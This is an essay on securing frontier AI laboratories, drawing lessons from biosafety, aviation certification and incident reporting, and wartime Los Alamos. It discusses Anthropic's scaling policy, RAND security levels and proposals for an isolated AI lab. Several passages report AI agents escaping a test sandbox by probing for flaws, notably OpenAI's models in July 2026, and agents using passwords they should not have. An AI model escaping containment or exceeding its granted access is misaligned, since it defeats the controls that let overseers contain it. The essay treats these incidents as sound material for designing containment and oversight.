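In the policy, Anthropic also promised to pause if it became able to build more capable models before it could meet the matching safety level.

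Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model needed this level, though it had not established that it did. It worried that the model might help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls. To access the weights, an employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically. Company laptops run only approved software, and changes to sensitive code need extra review. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, as RAND had recommended. It called these limits preliminary and said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks. About 5.2% of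 its employees worked on security or closely related tasks, within its target of 5 to 10%.

The standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", the company's term for employees who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic widened the insider exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the standard. The earlier wording excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

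Anthropic reasoned that amateur weapon-makers become a serious danger when many people can use an unguarded model, and that a trick for bypassing the safeguards is more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is reasonable, but one employee who posted the weights online would give everybody an unguarded model. The select agent rules instead concentrate on the people with access, and RAND's SL3 also covers insiders.

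### How the policy changed

The levels became looser with each major revision. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced several detailed requirements with general aims and raised the maximum gap between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause whether or not other companies did. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the precautions for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone, as RAND had said of SL5.

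These rested on the argument that if a careful company stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, thorough logging of AI development and published risk reports, but no guaranteed level of security. The company keeps the ASL-3 protections for existing dangers and no longer defines future levels by lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid".

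Some commitments to delay remain. Anthropic says it will hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. It will also hold one back if all its leading competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. It remains free to pause at other times.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as the end of a binary trigger. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but credited it with saying so openly before breaking them.

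The argument about competition is serious. In virology, the select agent laws address it by binding every American laboratory, so a careful one does not lose ground to a careless one. A single company cannot impose such rules on its competitors. The argument from uncertain tests is weaker. Under the BSL-4 rule for unfamiliar relatives of known deadly pathogens, uncertainty is a reason to keep the stricter precautions. Anthropic followed the same logic with Claude Opus 4, but it could do so only because it had already built the ASL-3 protections.

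### Where the comparison with viruses breaks down

Virologists usually know roughly what is in a vial before they open it, whereas AI developers create the hazard on site and learn what it can do by testing it during and after training. In a speech for the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, Anthropic compared this to a car industry in which any new car model might spontaneously develop a rocket boost.

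The tests can also miss abilities. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some evaluations had left out basic ways to draw out a model's full ability, such as letting it make several attempts or reason step by step. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people with biological work, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

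Virologists also handle samples before knowing how dangerous they are, as they did with the first samples of SARS. But a laboratory with an alarming new virus can send it to an existing BSL-4 facility. Nobody has a working SL5 data centre to receive an alarming new model, so the developer would have to build one first, based on a forecast of the model's danger, and start training inside it.

Unlike a virus, an AI agent can search for a way out, trying one route after another until it finds a flaw, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. An engineer who had replaced the cracked pipes at Pirbright could reasonably have expected the new ones to hold for years, but annual checks that the barriers work as designed are not enough for AI. Someone also has to attack the barriers from the inside, preferably with a model at least as capable as the one they are meant to contain.

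Virology and AI laboratories also differ in what counts as dangerous material. Researchers in a BSL-4 laboratory can email their results to colleagues, because a table of measurements can't infect anyone. This lets them keep a very tight physical barrier and still take part in ordinary science. An AI model and its outputs are both data, so a barrier strict enough to contain the model also hinders the work.

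Self-interest also gives AI engineers less reason than virology staff to follow tedious procedures. Someone who makes a careless mistake with Ebola is likely to be the first person to suffer from it, whereas an engineer who leaves a network connection open faces no such danger.

Biosafety rules assess the procedure as well as the microbe. This seems to be the part of the system that transfers best to AI, though Anthropic's levels mostly left it out. The same model is much less dangerous when it answers questions in text than when it runs code for days with access to other computers. A laboratory that set its precautions by model alone would either burden harmless work, as sending every HIV blood test to BSL-3 would, or underprotect risky work.

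## Aviation's certification, incident reporting and separated networks

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. Aviation regulators grade software by its task. They require far more evidence for software that moves an aircraft's controls than for software that shows films to passengers, even if the same company wrote both.

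### Software levels

Engineers first ask what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped working or did the wrong thing. The worse the outcome, the rarer it has to be. Under FAA guidance, a major failure, such as one that leaves the crew with much more work, can happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, has to be rarer than once in a billion hours.

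Nobody can test software for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, so the FAA looks at how carefully the company wrote and checked it. Most companies follow DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 69 |
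| C | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 |
| D | Slightly more work for the crew | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

*What is DO-178B?*, a guide to the previous edition by the software company AdaCore, gives fly-by-wire controls as an example of level A. In these controls, a computer passes the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. At this level, engineers have to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The tests must also show that each condition in the code affects the result. For example, if the software allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle, testers have to show that changing either condition alone changes whether reverse thrust is allowed.

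The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as one acceptable method among others, so companies don't have to use it. A company that does should meet every objective for the software's level and show the FAA its records on request. Before changing approved software, the company has to work out what else the change could affect and how much to retest.

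The FAA also gives guidance on software that mechanics load into a finished aircraft. Manufacturers should protect it against corruption, give mechanics a way to check that the right version has arrived, and prevent anyone from accidentally starting to load it during flight. A laboratory could apply similar checks to software it carries across an air gap.

All this can show that software meets its specification, but the safety of the specification depends on an earlier judgement, which Boeing got wrong with the 737 MAX.

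### The 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the new aircraft handle like older 737s. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed it down, as it was specified to do.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure instead of a catastrophic one because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption without simulating the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off. The lower rating also made it easier to justify relying on a single sensor.

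During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that nobody had presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete system, and that FAA staff did not know enough about it to judge it properly.

The FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer do much of the certification work on its behalf, partly because it lacks the staff to do it all. The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that some of these employees at Boeing knew of problems and did not tell the FAA. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of those who answered had felt undue pressure. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

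Indonesia's investigators also blamed a badly calibrated sensor and the airline's maintenance, so certification was not the only failure. But the FAA had a chance to prevent the second crash. After the first, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

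In 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf, and banned manufacturers from interfering with their work. FAA rules that took effect in 2024 standardised safety assessments for aircraft systems.

An AI company that rates the danger of its own model has the same incentive to choose a mild rating that Boeing had. A regulator with too few AI experts would also be tempted to delegate the work back to the company. The regulator should do the initial danger rating itself, since everything afterwards depends on it, and delegate the more routine checks.

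### Investigating accidents and near misses

Airlines must notify the NTSB immediately after an accident. Its investigators can examine the site, read flight and maintenance records and interview staff, but they cannot make rules. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) explains that rulemaking is the FAA's job. Congress made the NTSB fully independent in 1974 because an investigator may have to criticise the regulator, as the NTSB later did over the 737 MAX.

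Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty governing international aviation, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. US law also bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Companies and crews therefore have less to lose by being open with investigators, although prosecutors can still bring separate cases.

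New rules do not always follow closely from what investigators find. After a Colgan Air crash killed 50 people in 2009, the FAA raised the minimum experience for airline co-pilots to 1,500 flight hours. Both pilots on the flight already had more, and the NTSB's main finding was that the captain had reacted wrongly to a stall warning.

Investigators can learn even more from near misses, if people admit to them. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction about when to descend and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

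The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and its analysts remove identifying details before adding reports to a public database. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

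NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The reports show what can go wrong but not how often, because reporting is voluntary and a waiver gives some people an extra reason to report.

### Protecting aircraft from attack

Annex 17 of the same treaty covers deliberate attacks. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, adopted it in 1974 after a wave of hijackings. The annex requires each government to run a security programme that includes background checks, restricted areas at airports, and screening of passengers and bags. Since 2018, governments have also had to make sure that airlines and airports identify their critical computer systems and protect them in proportion to the risk.

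A barrier meant to keep outsiders out can also help a malicious insider. After the September 11 hijackings, the FAA required reinforced cockpit doors. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. An AI laboratory that reduces the number of people with access to its most secure systems should make sure someone can still check on those who remain.

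### The Boeing 787's connected networks

Older airliners kept their flight controls on networks that passengers' equipment could not reach. Boeing's design for the 787 grouped its networks into three domains: flight control and navigation, airline business and administration, and passenger entertainment and internet access. It connected the passenger domain to the other two. The FAA had no rule for such a connection, so it wrote special conditions, which are rules for a single aircraft design.

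The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2008) require the design to prevent "all inadvertent or malicious changes" to the other two domains, and any other harm to them, from anywhere in the passenger domain. Airbus objected that no manufacturer could prove this for the aircraft's whole life, because attacks evolve quickly. It argued that manufacturers could comply only by physically separating the domains, without even a shared satellite link, which it considered unworkable. It wanted the FAA to allow remaining weaknesses if a safety assessment found them acceptable.

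The FAA kept the rule's wording. It agreed that the rule allowed no harmful changes at all, but said Boeing could still connect the networks if it protected them well enough. The pilots' union asked that the crew be able to disconnect passengers. The FAA left this to Boeing, which could also have the system disconnect them automatically.

Another special condition, from the FAA (2007), covers access from outside the aircraft, including the links airlines use to send new software. It is less absolute, in that Boeing had to identify the threats and reduce the risks, and the FAA might judge any remaining weaknesses case by case. Airbus asked how far a risk had to be reduced. The FAA had written detailed criteria for the 787 but had no general answer yet.

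The FAA thus accepted a connection but demanded proof of separation. That proof could be no stronger than good engineering evidence, since nobody can test an aircraft against attacks that don't exist yet. In 2019 the security researcher Ruben Santamarta described flaws in 787 software that he had found on an unprotected Boeing server. He thought the flaws might help an attacker move from the passenger network towards more sensitive systems. Boeing replied that other defences would stop such an attack, and Santamarta had no aircraft to test it on.

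According to GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), nobody has reported a successful cyberattack on an aircraft's flight electronics, and the FAA's certification process matched all the key practices GAO had identified. This is encouraging, but there may have been few serious attempts. In 2020, GAO found that the FAA had no guidance for independent cybersecurity tests and did not include periodic testing in its monitoring.

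Older connections have had less scrutiny. Airbus pointed out in 2007 that ACARS, a system for text messages between aircraft and the ground, had no security requirements. In a second report with the same title, from September 2026, GAO found that the applications pilots and controllers use for text messages were still open to interception and forgery, so someone could, for example, send a fake message cancelling a flight's clearance.

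The FAA's *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024) proposed a general rule to replace the special conditions, as the European Union had done in 2020. But in June 2026 the FAA was still writing conditions for individual aircraft. The Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2026) covers Honeywell equipment that would connect the Boeing 757, a 1980s design, to outside networks. Honeywell had applied more than 14 months earlier.

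Regulators can also order repairs to aircraft already in service. The FAA gave owners of certain Bombardier business jets until September 2026 to fit locking features to their network interfaces. The order affected 1,313 US aircraft at an estimated cost of $887 each, according to The National Law Review's *The Federal Aviation Administration Adopts New Airworthiness Directive for Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026).

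A laboratory could treat an AI agent's sandbox like the 787's passenger domain and require that nothing inside it can alter the systems outside. The test environment that OpenAI's models escaped from in July 2026 would not have met this standard.

Boeing had an easier task than an AI laboratory does, because a passenger has only a few hours to attack an aircraft's networks, while an AI agent may have days. A connection to the agent's sandbox is therefore reasonable only if engineers can list everything that may cross it and keep that list short.

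The 787 rule addresses changes and damage, so it would do little to stop anyone from copying model weights. The FAA's 2024 proposal covers only attacks that could make an aircraft unsafe, and leaves others, such as the theft of passengers' card details, to separate rules.

### Proposals that borrow from aviation

Ortega argues that aviation, civilian nuclear power, risky life science and frontier AI are all "security-critical", because the worst case in each could kill thousands of people within months. On this view, the other three industries' incident rules are good templates for AI.

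Under Ortega's proposal, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model poses no unacceptable danger. The developer might claim, for instance, that the model can't help an amateur attack the electricity grid. Any event that weakens such a claim would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody.

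The developer would report the incident to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate any emergency response, then investigate with access to the model and the company's records. In Ortega's example, a developer discovers that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to grid employees. The agency warns the grid's operators, finds the trick that got past the model's safeguards, and orders all developers to test their models against it.

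This definition of an incident is more practical than the OECD's, which depends on whether an event could plausibly lead to serious harm. The engineer on duty may not know how a water plant works, but can compare the event with a written claim. Ortega admits that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible and suggests, as one remedy, that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims.

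The proposal covers only publicly released models, so it would probably have missed the July 2026 escape, which happened during OpenAI's own testing. Ortega notes that companies could also write these cases for internal use, and the escape is a strong reason to require them to. The proposal also lets one agency investigate incidents and order changes, whereas US aviation gives these powers to separate agencies. If the agency had reviewed the national security case beforehand, it would be investigating its own mistake.

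The comparison of death tolls doesn't show that aviation's methods would work for AI. Ortega's aviation example with thousands of deaths is September 11, which was an attack. The evidence that aviation's incident system works comes mostly from accidents, and the deadliest of those, at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI developers should document their safety decisions throughout development, as DO-178C requires for aircraft software, and have outsiders check them. Documentation would help a court decide who was responsible for a disaster and could protect a company that had taken proper care.

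They argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States. In 1932 a court held a tugboat's owner liable for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio, even though most tugs lacked one. A court could similarly find an AI company negligent for ignoring a sensible published standard, even if its competitors ignored it too.

Kierans and colleagues also claim that aviation's documentation rules have helped innovation by making liability more predictable, but they offer little evidence. The 737 MAX is a reason for caution about outside checks, because although Boeing produced plenty of documents, its own employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

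AI companies could also copy individual security practices without copying a regulatory system. For example, they might adopt two-person control from the nuclear industry, first voluntarily and later under government rules, and review the full list of practices twice a year. This would be quicker to start, but a practice can be less useful outside its original setting. Two people can watch each other handle a uranium container, but a second person who approves a change to thousands of lines of code may not understand it.

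### Many flights and few training runs

The most serious objection to copying aviation is that its safety record depends on many similar flights and on accidents that everyone can see. FAA controllers handle more than 44,000 flights a day, or about 16 million a year. A year without a fatal crash would show, with 95% confidence, that the risk was below about one in five million per flight. Ten frontier training runs without a disaster would show, with the same confidence, only that the risk was below about one in four per run. Even that assumes the runs were alike, but each is meant to produce a more capable model than the last.

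The objection is strongest against certification. The FAA can trust evidence about how a company writes software partly because decades of flights have shown that software written to accepted standards rarely causes crashes. Nobody has a comparable record linking an AI company's development process to how its models behave. As Kierans and colleagues point out, AI models can also gain abilities that nobody foresaw and can be dangerous during development, which aircraft software generally isn't. An AI certificate would therefore deserve much less trust than an aviation one, at least for now.

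Incident reporting depends less on large numbers. TWA's pilots could have avoided a disaster if they had heard about a single event, the United crew's near miss in 1974. AI agents also carry out vast numbers of tasks, so small failures, such as an agent using a password it should not have, may be common enough to study even if disasters are rare.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to reporting. A company can keep quiet about an AI agent that left its sandbox, whereas an airline can't hide a crash. Some US states now require developers to report serious incidents, but these laws work only if someone notices the incident and is willing to report it.

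A confidential system like NASA's would help with the second problem, but anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. Many thousands of pilots might have made a reported mistake, but there are only a handful of frontier laboratories, so a detailed account of a failed training run could identify the company and perhaps the engineer. The organisation collecting the reports would probably have to keep the originals secret and publish only general warnings, after checking that the warnings would not help attackers find weaknesses.

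## Compartmented research at Los Alamos, and proposals for an isolated AI laboratory

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, began in 1943 as a secret town where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. The US Army closed it to nearly everyone, whereas aviation regulators publish much of what they learn. Several writers now propose a similarly isolated AI laboratory. Supporters of these proposals can point out that the wartime laboratory built its bomb, and critics can point out that Soviet spies still got the design.

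### A closed town with open meetings

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. He put the bomb's designers behind guarded fences on a remote mesa at Los Alamos. Censors read their mail, and all letters to them went to one post office box in Santa Fe. Residents needed permission to travel far. Many scientists brought their families, so they had little reason to leave.

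Elsewhere in the project, Groves relied on strict compartmentation. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tens of thousands of people helped to enrich uranium, most without knowing why, so a spy among them could betray only a small part of the project. Groves also thought compartmentation made people more efficient, because it made them "stick to their knitting" rather than wander off into other interesting physics.

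Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, thought the problems of bomb design were too entangled for compartmentation, because a discovery in one group could force another to start again. He held a weekly colloquium where scientists from every division heard about the whole laboratory's progress and difficulties. Groves disliked it but tolerated it. Many physicists were reluctant to join a military project, and freedom to talk within the laboratory was one thing Oppenheimer could offer them. The openness probably helped in the summer of 1944, when measurements showed that the planned plutonium bomb would not work and the laboratory moved most of its effort to another design within weeks.

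Some of the best evidence for Oppenheimer's view comes from cases where secrecy slowed the work. The physicist Richard Feynman later described a team of soldiers at Los Alamos who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the calculations were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they started inventing better methods and working at night, and finished nine problems in three months. This is one man's recollection, and the team had also learned to run several problems at once, so knowing the purpose of the work may not account for the whole improvement.

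Compartmentation created a danger at Oak Ridge. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited the plant and found staff handling uranium solutions in a way that could have started a nuclear chain reaction. They had a rough idea of how much dry uranium was dangerous, but nobody had told them that water greatly reduces the amount needed. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain the physics, and the engineers redesigned the plant. An AI company that hid a new model's abilities from the engineers who run its sandbox would make the same mistake.

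### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain, where he began passing bomb research to the Soviet Union in 1941. He came to New York with a British team in late 1943 and worked on uranium enrichment. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos to work on implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. The Americans had accepted Britain's assurance that he was reliable.

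In 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He drove to Santa Fe for one of their meetings. He confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had deciphered wartime Soviet messages. By then the Soviet Union had tested a close copy of the American bomb. Historians often estimate that spying saved it a year or two, but this depends on guessing how long Soviet scientists would have taken without help.

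The fence and the censors did little to stop Fuchs, because he had permission to know the secrets and permission to leave the site.

Fuchs's spying is less clearly evidence against the colloquium. He worked on implosion, so he would have known the most valuable secret even under Groves's strictest rule. He had also spied successfully in New York, where compartmentation was tighter. However, he told British investigators that he had understood the scale of the American programme and the importance of plutonium only at Los Alamos. Compartmentation had apparently limited what he could betray from New York, and open discussion at Los Alamos probably let him report on parts of the bomb that other people had designed.

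At least three other Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos. One of them, the machinist David Greenglass, was not allowed to attend the colloquium, and he gave the Soviets only crude sketches of the parts he worked on. But he had no training in physics, so his lack of access may not be the main reason the sketches were crude. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens when he started spying, had much wider access and independently told the Soviets about implosion.

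This suggests that compartmentation can limit how much one spy takes from an AI laboratory, but that it cannot protect the project the spy works on. Only vetting the people on his project, or noticing what they did, could have stopped Fuchs.

### What a stand-down cost in 2004

Los Alamos remained a nuclear weapons laboratory after the war. In July 2004 its director suspended nearly all work there for the sake of safety and security, which led to a rare attempt to estimate the financial cost of such a shutdown.

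Shortly before the decision, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection, and staff reported two classified computer disks missing. Laboratory officials said that in both cases employees had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. Investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed, although staff had registered barcodes for them.

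GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and restarted the least dangerous first. Almost all of the 341 low-risk activities, such as administration and unclassified computing, were running again by mid-August 2004. The 18 most hazardous activities, which included work with nuclear materials and classified disks, mostly restarted between October and February. Some urgent work never stopped, but a few of those urgent activities remained under special supervision until May 2005.

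The stand-down delayed a final design review for a refurbished submarine warhead by three months and the opening of a major X-ray facility by six. Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, probably lost a year on its detonator checks because Los Alamos could not send it parts and data. The Air Force could not tell Los Alamos about the recall of a component used in its satellite sensors. Basic research suffered least because it had few fixed deadlines. Managers said almost all programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005, although some did so by cutting less important tests or leaving less time to analyse results.

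The laboratory put the cost at $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees it, gave an upper limit of $370 million. These figures are roughly 6% and 18% of the laboratory's annual running costs, which were about $2 billion.

| Cost | Laboratory's estimate | NNSA's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff on research programmes | $74 million | $196 million |
| Management and other support | $23 million | $154 million |
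| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | $24 million | $20 million |
| Total | $121 million | $370 million |

The laboratory's and NNSA's estimates of the stand-down's cost differed mainly because the laboratory had not recorded how people spent their time. GAO gives the example of a unit that costs $10,000 a day and normally spends 40% of its time on low-risk work. Once that work restarted, the laboratory counted only the other $6,000 as a cost of the stand-down. NNSA could not check who was doing what, so it counted the full $10,000 until all of the unit's work had restarted.

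They also treated support staff differently. The laboratory's estimate left out managers and administrators who had returned to work but were supporting programmes that were still suspended. Including them would have raised it to about $155 million. Even that figure might be too low, because some scientists passed the time by writing papers and clearing a backlog of minor projects, which the laboratory may have counted as normal work.

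GAO concluded that nobody could calculate the true cost. Neither figure was meant to include the later cost of fixing 3,047 less urgent problems that staff had found during the reviews.

These numbers measure an emergency stop, prompted partly by a laser accident, so they are a poor guide to the everyday cost of working securely. They are more relevant to an AI company that has to suspend its research suddenly, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Before any pause, such a company could rank its work by risk, which would save a lot of time, and set up accounting codes, which would let it measure the real cost. It should also count idle computers, which would probably cost more than idle staff.

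### An OpenAI model on a classified supercomputer

In May 2025 OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Scientists there and at two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

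Venado has no connection to the internet, but its users can reach the model from their desktop computers, much as other people use ChatGPT. The air gap therefore surrounds a whole network of cleared users, any of whom could still misuse the model or carry its output outside the gap.

The transfer shows that a finished model can be useful behind an air gap. OpenAI's claim a year earlier that weights are useful almost only online now looks too strong. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on the model. Neither he nor the laboratory's announcement gave any measure of how much the model had improved research there.

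Isolation had drawbacks here too. Venado at first served many kinds of science, and moving it to the secure network cut off some research projects. This was a major reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret work. An isolated model also gets no automatic updates, so someone has to bring in each new version.

The air gap mainly protects the laboratory's secrets. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) recommends air-gapped models for defence and research laboratories on similar grounds, because a cloud provider can see everything its customers type. It cites Samsung, whose confidential source code leaked through ChatGPT. OpenAI faces the opposite risk, since it now has to trust Los Alamos with a copy of its weights.

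Training a new model behind an air gap would be much harder than running o3 there, because developers need a steady supply of data and software rather than one large delivery.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Someone could carry a model's weights out of a laboratory in a briefcase, and could take many of the underlying ideas just by remembering them. A limit on outgoing data would not stop a thousand-word explanation of a training method, which takes up about six kilobytes, roughly one part in 170 million of a one-terabyte set of weights.

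Departing employees still know what their team has learned, even after the company cancels their passwords. Outsiders may also work out an idea from the finished product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Once one company had released such a model, its competitors knew that the approach worked.

RAND's researchers consulted 20 experts, mostly through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Most of the 44 attacks they list could also be used to steal model weights. Six are new, including drawing a secret out of someone in conversation, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees. The experts were most worried about attacks through people, and thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems. Because the researchers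 consulted so few experts, the scores are only a rough guide to which attacks are most likely to work.

A company's own AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant that can read all the company's code might reveal one team's secrets when answering a question from another team. A laboratory that divides its staff into compartments therefore has to divide its models' access in the same way.

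The five levels introduce these divisions gradually.

| Level | How the company divides knowledge | Examples of other new measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No formal divisions | Monitoring of important computers for intrusions |
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Security training, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Named compartments with their own confidentiality agreements | No personal devices for research, monitoring of unusual behaviour |
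| 4 | Encryption separates the compartments | Compulsory holidays, reporting of relationships, no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere |
| 5 | Separate facilities and suppliers | No remote work on insights, government-style vetting, possibly housing on site |

Level 5 looks a lot like wartime Los Alamos from the outside, but inside it follows Groves and not Oppenheimer.

The experts disagreed about whether this was worth it. Those with a background in intelligence mostly considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against foreign states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures justified the expense. Whether they stressed the need for security or the harm to research, the experts generally did not deny the other, and none of them quantified either.

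Whether to compartment research depends largely on how long an idea stays valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some ideas give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover or surpass them. Strict compartments make little sense for these ideas, because the restrictions might slow the company more than a leak would help its competitors. They make more sense for the few ideas that would stay valuable for years, as long as people working on safety can still learn what they need to know.

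### The Island, MAGIC and a national project

Some writers want to go further and move the most advanced AI research to one isolated place. In an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, the British investor Ian Hogarth described "the Island", a highly secure, air-gapped facility for building AI far beyond human ability. Governments would outlaw such work elsewhere, and companies could sell the resulting systems only once they were provably safe.

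Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) worked out a similar plan in more detail in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. An international treaty would give one institution the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member countries would require cloud companies to block any other training run above a set size (they suggest a trillion trillion arithmetic operations). Development of narrower systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

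MAGIC's scientists would do compartmented research on air-gapped systems and face background checks, monitoring of their private lives and prison for leaks. They would first try to build provably safe versions of existing models. If they failed, they would stop and wait for new ideas. All member countries would share the benefits of successful research, such as new medicines.

Later versions give the United States a larger role. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US, its allies and AI companies that would consolidate the largest training runs at secure sites. It would start with a pilot project and absorb the remaining projects later. Members would get access to scarce AI chips, which would give countries a reason to join.

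In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) consider how the US government could run a superintelligence project. They interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers and former intelligence officers, and concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Some insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. No theft of this kind has been publicly confirmed, and anonymous testimony is hard to check. Harris and Harris propose building a new data centre designed for security from the start, and running operations to disrupt rival countries' projects.

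### Would one site be easier to guard?

All these plans assume that a government can guard one site, or a few, better than many. This is quite convincing for weights, but a spy or saboteur who gets into a single site can reach everything at once. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and its purpose stayed hidden from the American public for years. Hausenloy and colleagues cite this as proof that secrets can be kept, but the Soviet Union knew the project's purpose.

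The site would also be large and rely on many outside suppliers for equipment. Belfield estimates that the data centre for a leading training run in 2030 could use five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Harris and Harris warn that American data centres depend on Chinese-made components that could contain hidden means of spying or sabotage, and that replacing these suppliers would take years.

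Staffing is another difficulty. MAGIC would recruit from many countries, and the proposal acknowledges that this conflicts with security. Harris and Harris worry about the large share of researchers at American laboratories who are Chinese nationals. But a rule based on nationality would exclude many loyal people and miss some spies. Wartime Los Alamos depended heavily on European refugees. One of them, Fuchs, was a spy, but so were Hall and Greenglass, who were both born in New York.

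### Would isolation contain accidents?

An air gap would have blocked the route that OpenAI's models used in July 2026. But an isolated laboratory is useful to the world only if something leaves it, and an approved release can go wrong, as it did with the SARS virus in Beijing. Hausenloy and colleagues see a similar risk in sharing research. A technique for getting more ability out of small, safer models could also make the largest models elsewhere much more powerful, so they propose checking all research before sharing it, even with member countries.

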